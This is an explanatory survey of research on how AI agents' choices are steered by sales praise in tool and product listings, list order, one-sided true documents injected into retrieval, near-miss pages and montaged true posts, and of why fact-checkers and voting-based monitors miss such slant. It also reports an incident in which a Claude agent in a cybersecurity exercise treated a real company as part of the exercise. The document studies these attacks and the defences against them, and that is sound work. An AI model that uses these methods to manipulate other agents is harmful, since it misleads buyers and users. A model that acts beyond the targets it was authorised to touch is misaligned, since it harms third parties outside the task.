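Shopping is a clean test of framing because sellers write the text themselves, an experimenter can change the wording while holding the price and specifications fixed, and the model has to choose. Much sales language, such as "world-class", also makes no claim that anyone could check.

Praise that sways an AI's choice between two equally good products doesn't harm the buyer, so an experiment can show harm only if the praised product is worse or more expensive.

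### Praise between equal tools

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) studied public registries of tools for agents, such as weather services and email senders, where each provider writes its own listing. In each trial, a model received a user's request and two listings, and had to call one of the tools. The listings described the same function and differed in one respect, such as a line of praise. Wang used neutral filler to even out their length and tested every pair in both orders. Wang set the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

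The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's share of picks, in percentage points.

| Added to one listing | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof (other people chose it) | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
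| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

Using all four kinds of praise together raised nano's picks of the tool from 53% to 96% and mini's from 47% to 90%. For three types of tool that Wang held back until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a clear effect for these types, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points.

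In both models, a specification (a 9 km forecast grid) did about as well as one superlative, and in nano it did 16 points worse than the four kinds of praise together. An agent looking for evidence should give the specification more weight than the praise. In an earlier exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to the praise didn't help further, although three of the four models were already choosing the praised tool nearly every time.

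The results are provisional because independent raters have not yet checked whether any of the praise contains a verifiable claim. For example, a buyer could in principle check a claim about popularity. The superlatives are the clearest case of praise without information.

In Wang's exploratory experiments, which covered more models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the tool with sales copy over one with a neutral description 68% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so about 95% of the time, and three OpenAI models fell in between. These figures probably overstate the usual effect, since Wang chose types of tool that had shown large effects before, and the sales copy was longer and included words such as "fastest". When one of five tools had sales copy, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked that tool every time. Claude picked it 47% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

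### First on the list

When the two listings were identical, nano and mini picked the first one about 86% of the time, so moving a tool from second place to first raised its share by 72 points. Praise raised a tool's share by 43 points, close to the most it could add from a starting point of about 50%. Praise outweighed order when a plain tool came first and a praised one second. Nano chose the praised tool 98% of the time and mini 82%.

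The preference for first place isn't universal. In the exploratory trials with two neutral listings, Claude picked the second 79% of the time.

### What a sales line is worth in money

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an agent would have its user pay for a product with a sales line. They showed models two products with matching ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model recommends it at a price premium of g, the sentence's price equivalent is

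the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

The table gives price equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price. Jev is the decision model from the earlier gain-loss tests.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best-seller, "chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
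| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gain wording against loss wording | 22.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

For GPT-4o, adding "A popular choice" to the description of a $130 pair of headphones offset a price increase of about 90 cents, and an empty sales claim offset an increase of 1.1%. Yet a similar line about popularity raised a tool's share by 16 to 18 percentage points in Wang's experiment. Vague praise probably works as a tie-breaker. It can decide many choices when nothing else separates two options, but a small difference in price outweighs it. At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always chose the product with an added sentence, even a neutral one, but this advantage disappeared once that product cost about 2% more. Similarly, being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2% for the models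 that responded strongly to price.

Specific claims were worth more, but a model may be right to follow them, since popularity and expert opinion can be evidence of quality. GPT-4o's choices also depended on who the experts were. The same recommendation was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine when it came from "audio experts".

The last row is harder to defend because both products had the same return rate. One product's page contained "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o recommended the first product at least half the time until it cost 22% more, or about $29 on a $130 pair. A buyer who follows that advice pays extra for nothing. However, a seller controls only its own page, and no competitor would volunteer the sentence about returns. A test of what a seller could gain alone would need a competitor's page that also uses the favourable wording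 or gives no return rate.

The results also show a weakness in counting choices. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with "only a few left" 95% of the time and the one that buyers "keep" 72% of the time. By that count, scarcity is the stronger technique, but its effect was equivalent to a price difference of only 1.6%, compared with 22.3% for the claim that buyers keep the product. Price equivalents also have a weakness, because they depend on how strongly price affects a model's choices. Claude Sonnet's 1.6% for expert advice partly reflects its strong preference for the cheaper product.

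A seller can also try several wordings and keep the best. Buecheler and colleagues had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one product description, all with the same facts and sales claims. The versions' price equivalents for GPT-4o ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. This test covered only one pair of products.

### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

Prices are easy to compare because both products show them in dollars, but other requirements are harder to compare. Wang also tested praise on tools whose limits were too low for the user's request, with a capable tool as the alternative. The table shows how often each model picked the inadequate tool without praise and with all four kinds of praise.

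| What the user needs | Inadequate tool | Capable tool | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% | not tested |
| 15 web sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| A 5-minute program run | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| A meeting for 40 people | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| An email to 120 people | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% → 20% | not tested |
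| Analysis of 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

Praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51%, excluding the program run and the data analysis, which were among the types of tool Wang held back. Mini made mistakes only in web search, where an agent could arguably collect 15 sources by searching several times. The file task was difficult for nano even without praise, perhaps because it mixes megabytes and gigabytes.

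By contrast, in eight types of task, praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the required region or language. For example, neither model chose a US-only weather service when the user asked about Nairobi. A model can rule out a tool as soon as it reads a regional limit, but it has to compare a numerical limit with the request. That could explain the difference, but Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data. Praise also made the listings longer in these tests, so length may account for part of its effect. Showing the limits in separate data fields reduced the mistakes.

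In exploratory tests, Claude picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, while DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini never did. When the praised tool had a numerical limit instead, those three models picked it 75% to 100% of the time. But the limit was soft. The tool returned five search results instead of ten, for a task that called for broad coverage.

The hardship-story experiments suggested that a clear rule protects a decision, and some shopping results support this. The MIT Media Lab used its ABxLab software to test 17 shopping agents in more than 80,000 experiments and found that a user's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, worked almost like hard rules. Without such preferences, product order, ratings, prices and sales nudges strongly influenced the agents' choices, much more than they influenced people's.

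But irrelevant reviews can still sway models that have a rule for choosing. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models a rule that determined the best product, then added reviews of features that the rule ignored. Adding these reviews for a product that broke a hard requirement made the models 13.5 percentage points more likely to choose it. For a product that met the requirements but cost more, the increase was 8.1 points.

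Which product the review was about mattered much more than whether it was favourable. Moving the review from the best product to an inferior one shifted the choice by 17 points, while replacing criticism with praise shifted the choice by only 2. A negative review could therefore help the product it criticised, presumably by drawing attention to it.

Some of the effect of praise in Wang's study may also come from attention, because the filler sentences in the plain listings described the directory and not the tool. But attention can't easily explain the whole effect, because promises such as "Leave your users delighted" also add a sentence to the listing, and they gained only 4 to 6 points, compared with 31 to 39 for a superlative. Buecheler and colleagues also found that a strong popularity claim was still worth 10.6% with GPT-4o when the other product had a neutral sentence of the same length.

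### Sales techniques that backfire

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Beware* that describing a product as scarce or exclusive made models less likely to recommend it, although such descriptions often make people want a product more. They gave six models ten invented products and asked for suggestions without stating any particular needs. They then added a sales technique to one product's description and repeated the request 100 times.

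For coffee machines, the recommendation rate changed as follows, in percentage points across the models that showed a clear effect.

| Technique | Change in recommendation rate |
|---|---|
| Social proof | +10 to +20 |
| Claimed discount | +10 to +37 |
| Scarcity | −14 to −22 |
| Exclusivity | −24 to −30 |

Appeals to authority, storytelling and several other techniques had mixed effects. The averages include only products whose rate changed significantly, so they overstate the effect on a typical product. For Llama-405B, the 20-point gain from social proof is based on three of the ten coffee machines. A single sentence written by a marketing expert, such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!", worked better than the subtler rewrites, with gains of 22 to 42 points.

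The claimed discounts were false because the price stayed the same, so they fall outside the four truthful routes. They often helped a product more than a real halving of its price did, possibly because a very low price made the models doubt the product's quality.

Avoiding a scarce product can be reasonable, since the user may not be able to buy it. In Buecheler and colleagues' equal-price test, GPT-4o nearly always picked the product with few left in stock, while Claude Sonnet picked it only 19% of the time.

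Even when it reasoned in writing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still recommended products with social proof about 15 points more often and those described as exclusive 31 points less often. A request for coffee-machine suggestions has no exact payoffs to calculate with, unlike the earlier gambles.

Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the test with real Amazon listings and found smaller effects on fewer products. For three laptops, social proof raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13% and from 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer and often contain sales language already, so adding one more technique changes them less.

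### Pages written for AI readers

Sellers can use AI to tailor product descriptions to AI shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a seller's agent made simple changes to a description to suit the buyer's query, and some of these changes produced large gains in market share.

A writer who compares several products has more control than any one seller, because they describe both the favourite and its competitors. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this with a benchmark called FramingBench. The benchmark applies 19 influence techniques from advertising and communication research to the documents a model uses to rank products, but keeps the specifications the same. It covers ten types of consumer product. All seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, changed their rankings.

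The most effective technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. The size of that effect depends on how often the product came first before the rewrite, which would be 20% of the time with five equally good products. Ordinary comparison articles may use weaker techniques.

Companies are already writing for AI readers, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Kapelke (2025), in *GEO Is the New SEO*, describes First Page Sage, a marketing firm with about 70 web pages designed to convince AI systems that it leads its field in various industries. When asked about agencies for cybersecurity companies, ChatGPT described the firm as "frequently ranked No. 1", based on a page on the firm's own website.

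Big brands are also investing in mentions on third-party sites to become more visible in AI answers, according to Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026). One start-up, Stacker, distributes sponsored content from companies such as DoorDash and Unilever to thousands of publishers.

Some advice to companies favours information over praise. In The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo*, the co-founder of an agency that specialises in influencing AI systems recommends clarity, thoroughness and extreme detail, and warns that "vibe" won't be enough. In Wang's experiment, the compliment worked as well as the detail, so competing companies all have reason to supply both. If every provider adds equally effective praise, each keeps its original share, but any provider that stops will lose business to the rest.

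## Can an answer be steered by choosing which true documents a model reads?

Sales language can only help a supplier whose page the agent reads. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the agent reads only a handful of fetched documents. Someone who fills that set with accurate but one-sided text may be able to steer the answer without praising anything.

### How a few passages crowd out the rest

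Retrieval software compares the question's embedding, E(q), with that of each stored passage, E(d). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between these two lists of numbers:

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (|E(q)| × |E(d)|).

A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The software passes the highest-scoring passages to the model, often the top five.

The formula scores each passage separately, and the score doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, who wrote it or whether it repeats another one. Suppose a buyer asks which valves last longest in salt water, and the best independent page, a long survey of marine equipment, scores 0.75. A supplier publishes a page that answers exactly this question and scores 0.90. Four rewordings of that page will score nearly as high, because similar texts have similar embeddings. The supplier's pages then take all five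 places. The supplier needs only as many pages as there are places, however large the collection is, as long as its pages outscore the others.

Wu and Saxena tested this with Epistemic Bias Injection (EBI), their name for adding accurate but one-sided passages to a collection. They used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages. For each question, a language model told to stay factual wrote ten passages for each of two sides. About nine in ten of these passages matched the question more closely than the Wikipedia pages did. The table shows which texts ranked in the top five when the researchers added passages for one side.

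| Passages added | Places held by added passages | Places held by relevant Wikipedia pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64% |
| 1 | 19–20% | 54% |
| 5 | 92–93% | 6–7% |
| 10 | 97–98% | 1–2% |

A single added passage nearly always reached the top five. Five were enough to take almost every place, so another five made little difference.

The test probably favoured the attacker. Many of the Wikipedia pages were longer than 10,000 tokens, and a long page on a broad subject may match a specific question less closely than a passage written to answer it. Systems that split pages into short passages might retrieve ordinary material more often. A public search engine can also use a site's reputation and the links to it, which this ranking did not use.

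### Measuring how far an answer leans

To find out whether the added passages changed the answers, Wu and Saxena needed a number for how far a text leans towards one side. They take several passages with different views on the question and find the direction in which their embeddings vary most, known as the first principal component. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the polarisation score of a text d is its projection on u:

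score(d) = u · E(d).

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Two passages in favour have embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two against have (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). These points lie mostly along a diagonal, so u is (0.71, 0.71). Both passages in favour score 2.1, and both against score −2.1. A more strongly supportive passage at (2, 2) scores 2.8. One at (1, −1) scores 0, because it differs from the others in a way unrelated to the main disagreement.

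The method doesn't need anyone to label the passages as for or against. But it finds the largest difference between the passages whatever the cause, so if they varied more in technical detail than in opinion, the score would measure technical detail. As a check, Wu and Saxena had another language model, GPT-5.2, rate passages on 50 questions from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the scores, but Wu and Saxena have not compared the scores with ratings from independent people.

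The next table shows how far the added passages moved three models' answers. A shift of 100% is as large as the average lean of an answer without added passages. Each cell gives one figure for each of the opposing sides.

| Model | 1 passage added | 5 added | 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79%, 100% | 132%, 179% | 140%, 178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67%, 92% | 125%, 203% | 132%, 203% |
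| GPT-4.1 | 40%, 36% | 115%, 185% | 122%, 201% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, moved much less than the others after one added passage, but about as much after ten. A better model may be able to weigh a one-sided passage against the other four, but it can't do this when all five come from the same side. The prompt told the models to think critically, but this didn't prevent the shift.

The effect seems to be weaker when the model also reads more ordinary passages. Ten added passages moved DeepSeek's answers by only 31–38% on questions from Reddit discussions, which had about 50 ordinary passages each, while the Wikipedia questions had about ten. The two collections also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

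These results show that the answers moved, but not that they became worse. The questions have no agreed answer, and a shift could bring an answer closer to the balance of evidence if the original documents leaned the other way. It is also unclear how large a shift must be for a reader to notice it. Wu and Saxena also use the score in a filter called BiasDef, so its meaning matters as much for defence as for measuring the attack.

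### Selection without rewriting

In the EBI experiments, a model wrote new passages to argue one side, so their effect could have come from how they argued as well as from the absence of other views. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, separated the effect of selection from that of writing by drawing every document from one pool of 100 short posts about remote work, written by a language model. Each of five positions, from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote, had 20 posts with the same mix of calm and heated language.

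Agents read 50 of these posts and then recommended either a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement or a remote-first policy. Llama 3.2-3B was given balanced and pro-remote selections, and recommended remote work in all 50 trials with each. When 40 of the posts were pro-office and the other ten neutral, it recommended a hybrid arrangement in 34 of 50 trials.

Another control tested the order of the posts. The agent always read the same 50, but either the pro-office or the pro-remote ones came last. On a scale from 0 (office) to 2 (remote), this changed the average recommendation by 0.06, which could be chance, compared with 0.68 for changing which posts it read. This comparison comes from only one small model, because the other model tested, Gemma 4-e4b, recommended hybrid in all 300 trials. The result doesn't contradict the strong preference for the first listing in the tool experiments,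 because the model there was choosing between the listed items, while here it used the list as evidence for a separate decision.

Llama's shift could be reasonable if it treated the posts as a fair sample. In a related experiment, Usman gave seven other open models 45 documents at once, with or without a warning that an untrusted ranking system might have over-represented one viewpoint. Without the warning, switching between pro-office and pro-remote documents moved the average recommendation by about 0.6 points. The warning reduced this shift by only 0.025 points, which could be due to chance. A reader who believed the warning should have stopped treating the number of documents on each side as evidence. But the arguments could still reasonably persuade a reader who saw few or no replies to them.

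### Testing an agent with five documents

Usman's main proposal is a cheap way to find out which agents are easy to steer, called a counterfactual evidence audit. The tester gives an agent k pro-office documents in one run and k matching pro-remote documents in another. If Y is the recommendation on the scale from 0 to 2, the effect of selection is

Δ(k) = average of [Y after pro-office documents − Y after pro-remote documents].

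A value of 0 means selection makes no difference on average, and −2 means it decides the answer completely. The audit measures Δ(5) and uses it to forecast Δ(45), which the tester measures with different documents.

Usman tried this on three open models kept aside for the final test, using six workplace decisions for each. Across the 18 combinations, the forecasts were wrong by 0.17 points on average, compared with 0.44 for always predicting no effect. Usman counted a combination as susceptible if the larger set of documents moved the recommendation by at least 0.2 points. The audit flagged nine combinations, all correctly, but missed four others. An agent that the audit flags is therefore probably susceptible, but one that passes may be too. The evidence for RAG is weaker, because the audit's link with the effect of supplying 45 documents at once was smaller and could be due to chance (p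 = 0.07).

Usman also tested three versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 models. After 45 one-sided documents, the largest of the 18 effects was 0.40 points, and none was statistically significant once Usman corrected for the number of tests. This suggests that these agents are harder to steer than several of the small open models, but 20 pairs of runs for each decision were too few to rule out moderate effects. Usman can't say whether the difference is due to the models or to the software around them.

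The May version of the study, *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026), made broader claims. It reported that a one-sided feed could raise the share of runs in which the model made a particular decision from 5% to 100%, but only if the model didn't already have a firm preference. It also reported effects on security decisions, such as whether to remove an approval step before new software goes live. In the October version, Usman acknowledges that the original feeds differed in relevance, style and source as well as in viewpoint. That version drops the general claim about existing preferences and limits its conclusions to remote work.

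### True answers to the wrong question

To show that true documents cause mistakes, researchers need questions with right answers. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used four sets of such questions and gave search agents pages that answered slightly different questions. For example, the singer Mercedes Sosa released two studio albums from 2001 to 2009, but "two" is the wrong answer to a question about 2000 to 2009. They use "lazy grounding" to mean carrying over an answer without checking that the evidence fits the question.

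They tested three agents on 100 questions from each set. For every question, they added ten records about a neighbouring question to the ordinary search results. The agent saw the ten results most similar to its query.

| Agent | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Largest loss (points) | Runs that gave the neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 8.9 | 17.3 | 18–36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5 | 12.3 | 15–29% |
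| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.3 | 5.3 | 5–14% |

The three agents lost an average of 5.9 points, but Gemini differed greatly from the other two. On one set, its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one of those cases, it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

The added pages didn't mislead an agent just by appearing in its search results. The researchers examined 100 runs each of Tongyi and Gemini on the questions where Tongyi lost 17.3 points. The added pages appeared in the results in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2.

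Repeating the same distraction also seems to make it more effective. In a separate test, Tongyi answered 49.5% of questions correctly when all ten pages gave the same neighbouring answer, and 73.0% when the pages covered several neighbouring questions. An attacker may therefore mislead a model more often by supplying pages that all give the same answer.

As a simple defence, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question and its constraints in view, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. This prompt cut the share of neighbouring answers, which an attacker would want, from 20.7% to 14.3%. But accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, compared with about 64% without them.

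Some of the added pages may have been false. Human annotators checked 40 of the neighbouring answers and confirmed 34. But all 40 were wrong for the original question, so an agent that gave any of them had made a mistake.

A valve supplier could use the same weakness by publishing an accurate page that meets every requirement in a common query except one. For example, if buyers ask for valves that withstand a certain pressure at 200 °C, the page could give a pressure rating clearly labeled as applying at room temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sellers might do something similar, but they tested only factual questions, not purchases.

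### Conclusions that no document states

In lazy grounding, the page contains the wrong answer. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies true reports that lead a reader to a conclusion none of them states. Its system, Generative Montage, uses language models to select reports about a news event, turn them into short posts and arrange the posts to suggest a chosen rumour. One of the models checks the posts against the source reports. The system's name comes from film editing, in which viewers infer connections between successive shots.

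The researchers expanded the study in November in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026). One example concerns a rumour that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, was the first victim. Seven posts placed him at the scene near the start of the attack, described a confrontation and the public tributes to him, and reported his death. A model that read them judged the rumour true, explaining that the timeline suggested an early encounter.

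The posts don't give the order of the deaths. The gunmen killed twelve people that day, and they shot Merabet in the street as they fled, after killing people inside the building. If a reader knows only that he was one of the twelve, the chance that he died first is 1 in 12. If the reader also knows that he was among the first three people attacked, the chance is still only about 1 in 3. The model treated his early place in the story as his place in the order of deaths.

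Hu and colleagues tested 1,090 rumours from six events on 14 models. Twelve models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Commercial models accepted 74% on average, and open models 70%. The newest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the fewest, at 42.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 76.7% and Claude 3 Haiku 91.5%, so the averages may overstate the risk for current models.

Accepting a rumour was not always a factual error, because the rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones. One unverified claim, that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam, turned out to be correct. The mistake in such cases is to say that the posts support the claim when they don't. The models also had to answer "true" or "false", so they couldn't say that the posts were inconclusive.

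It would help to know how often models accept the same rumours after reading randomly chosen true posts about the event, but the closest figures come from simpler tests. When three small open models read no posts, they accepted 0–6% of rumours if told to judge by the evidence supplied, and 6–20% if told to use their general knowledge. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 26.8% when a single model produced the posts from one prompt, 77.0% with the full system, and 69.7% with the full system minus the step that arranges the posts. As in Usman's experiment, the order of the documents seems to matter less than their content.

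Acceptance also varied with the posts used. When the researchers replaced real names with fictional ones and generated new posts, acceptance by three small models fell from 57–89% to 37–64%. Changing only the names in the existing posts made almost no difference. The new posts were apparently less persuasive, so these rates depend on the batch of posts as much as on the models.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the posts that most persuaded six open models. Removing the most influential post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a randomly chosen post. But adding the influential posts to ordinary reports of the same event didn't consistently make the rumour more believable. Their effect depended on the surrounding posts, so checking each post's accuracy would miss it. The researchers' Grounded Monitor instead checks whether any post directly supports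 the conclusion.

The January paper claimed that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but its evidence was weak. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of rumours by only a few points on one event. The more capable commercial models tended to accept fewer rumours. In November, Hu and colleagues concluded only that asking for reasoning hadn't prevented the errors.

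### From simulations to the public web

All these attacks were simulated. Wu and Saxena added passages to a collection on their own server, Hu and colleagues used simulated social media accounts, and Usman's posts were synthetic. Zhang and colleagues kept their pages off the public web to avoid contaminating the benchmarks for future agents. They added the pages directly to the pool that supplied the agent's search results, so they didn't test whether a search engine would have found and ranked the pages.

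Companies can sometimes get a model to use text from their own websites. ChatGPT, for example, repeated praise from the website of the marketing firm First Page Sage. But that praise may be inaccurate, so the case doesn't show that selecting true facts can steer an answer on the public web.

Hu and colleagues also point to a case in which an agent drew an unsupported conclusion from true facts, though no one was trying to mislead it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise had treated a real company as part of the exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and its systems were accessible from the exercise network, but neither fact showed that the company had agreed to take part.

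## Why do fact-checkers and consistency monitors miss slant?

A set of true statements that all lean one way can pass two kinds of automatic check that developers use on what a model reads and writes. A fact-checker compares individual claims with evidence and labels them supported, refuted or undecided. A consistency monitor looks for disagreement, for example between repeated answers or between sources.

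### How a fact-check loses the slant

An automated fact-check of a long text usually splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each claim, and then labels each one. The first step removes much of the slant. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that uses a language model to rewrite each sentence so that only the verifiable parts remain. *VERISCORE* (2024) likewise ignores subjective opinions. Here is what such a system would do with three versions of the valve supplier's page.

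| On the page | Claims the system extracts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "An impressive eight of the ten batches passed" | Eight of the ten batches passed | Supported |
| Eight passes in the opening paragraph, two failures in an appendix | Eight batches passed; two failed | Supported |
| "The March, May and June batches passed" | The March batch passed; the May batch passed; the June batch passed | Supported |

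The system drops "impressive", but the agent still reads the word. The system also drops the emphasis on the passes, because emphasis isn't a claim. The third page omits the two failures, so they never reach the list, which the system builds from claims in the text. Even if the evidence search finds a report on the failures, that report doesn't contradict the statement that the March batch passed.

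Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim has lost important context. For example, a system might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, then wrongly reject the claim because Smith opposes regulation in other areas. They compare each claim with a fuller version and treat missing context as a problem if it changes the verdict. But the fuller version draws only on the text being checked, so it can't restore what the supplier of that text left out.

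Splitting a text into separate claims also hides how those claims relate. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a language model retell 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a couple's breakup. The reordered version puts the woman's outing with another man before the violence, so she seems to have provoked it. FactScore, which checks each small fact separately, scored 50.5 at telling accurate summaries from reordered ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini did better by judging the whole text at once, but scored only 64.2.

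The reordered stories aren't strictly truthful, because they present events as happening in the wrong sequence. FactScore missed even this falsehood because no single claim contained it. Zheng and colleagues' checker, which also verifies the order of events, did over 8% better than earlier claim-by-claim methods. Checking the order would help detect a false timeline, but not the slant created by presenting three flattering test results in the correct order.

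### Checking one-sided passages

Wu and Saxena ran a fact-checker, WikiCheck, on the accurate but one-sided passages from their EBI experiments. It labelled each sentence separately.

| Passages | Sentences left undecided | Supported, among the sentences it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 63% |
| Written for one side | 69% | 73% |
| Written for the other side | 68% | 79% |

The one-sided passages looked more reliable than the ordinary ones. Multiplying the averages shows that WikiCheck refuted roughly 7–8% of all sentences in the one-sided passages and 11% in the ordinary ones. A filter that removed the passages with the most refuted sentences would tend to remove ordinary material first. Wu and Saxena attribute the many undecided sentences partly to definitions and descriptions that make no checkable claim, and partly to gaps in the checker's evidence.

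WikiCheck makes mistakes, and some sentences look false only when it reads them out of context, so the test can't show that every one-sided passage was true. But a more accurate checker would still miss slant, because it would label true one-sided sentences "supported" even more often.

Adding a "half-true" label could help fact-checkers catch some half-truths. *Beware of deception* (2023) points out that the information a half-truth hides often neither follows from the claim nor contradicts it, so a standard comparison of the two gives a neutral result. The paper describes a model trained to label claims true, false or half-true. Such a model still needs a text that mentions the hidden information.

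### Why voting doesn't remove a shared lean

A common consistency check asks a model the same question several times and takes the majority answer. Suppose that a purchasing agent wrongly orders a poor valve 30% of the time after reading balanced documents, and 70% of the time after reading one-sided ones. If its random errors are independent, the majority will be wrong this often:

| Number of answers | Balanced documents | One-sided documents |
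|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 15 | 5% | 95% |

Voting favors whichever answer the model is more likely to give, so it corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces an error that the documents make likely. Such an error can't be detected from the amount of disagreement, because the answers in both columns split 70 to 30 on average, and only the majority answer differs.

The same applies if the agent estimates a valve's reliability and the system averages n estimates. Let b be the amount by which the documents shift every estimate, and σ the standard deviation of the random variation between estimates. The expected squared error of the average is

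b² + σ²/n.

If b and σ are both 10 percentage points, the typical error is 14.1 points for one estimate and 10.2 for the average of 25. Averaging more estimates never brings the error below 10. A monitor can measure σ from the spread of the estimates, but it can't measure b that way because b doesn't affect the spread.

Repeated answers also share errors that have nothing to do with slant. The correlation between errors, ρ, measures how far they tend to occur together. N votes then carry about as much information as

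N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Adding more voters has limited value. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows, the variance of the vote share doesn't shrink to zero if the correlation stays positive.

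### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. It used five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, making ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

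More capable models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

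Mixing strong and weak models makes their votes more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. A majority vote among eleven leading and small models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models above. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

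These tests used ordinary questions, not slanted text. If every model reads the same one-sided documents, that is another reason they may all make the same mistake.

The Generative Montage experiments, in which true posts suggested an unsupported rumour, come closer to this situation. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times and took a majority vote, which still accepted 59.6–75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When they gave a judge model the original posts and the five runs' reports, including their reasoning, it accepted 57.7–69.5%.

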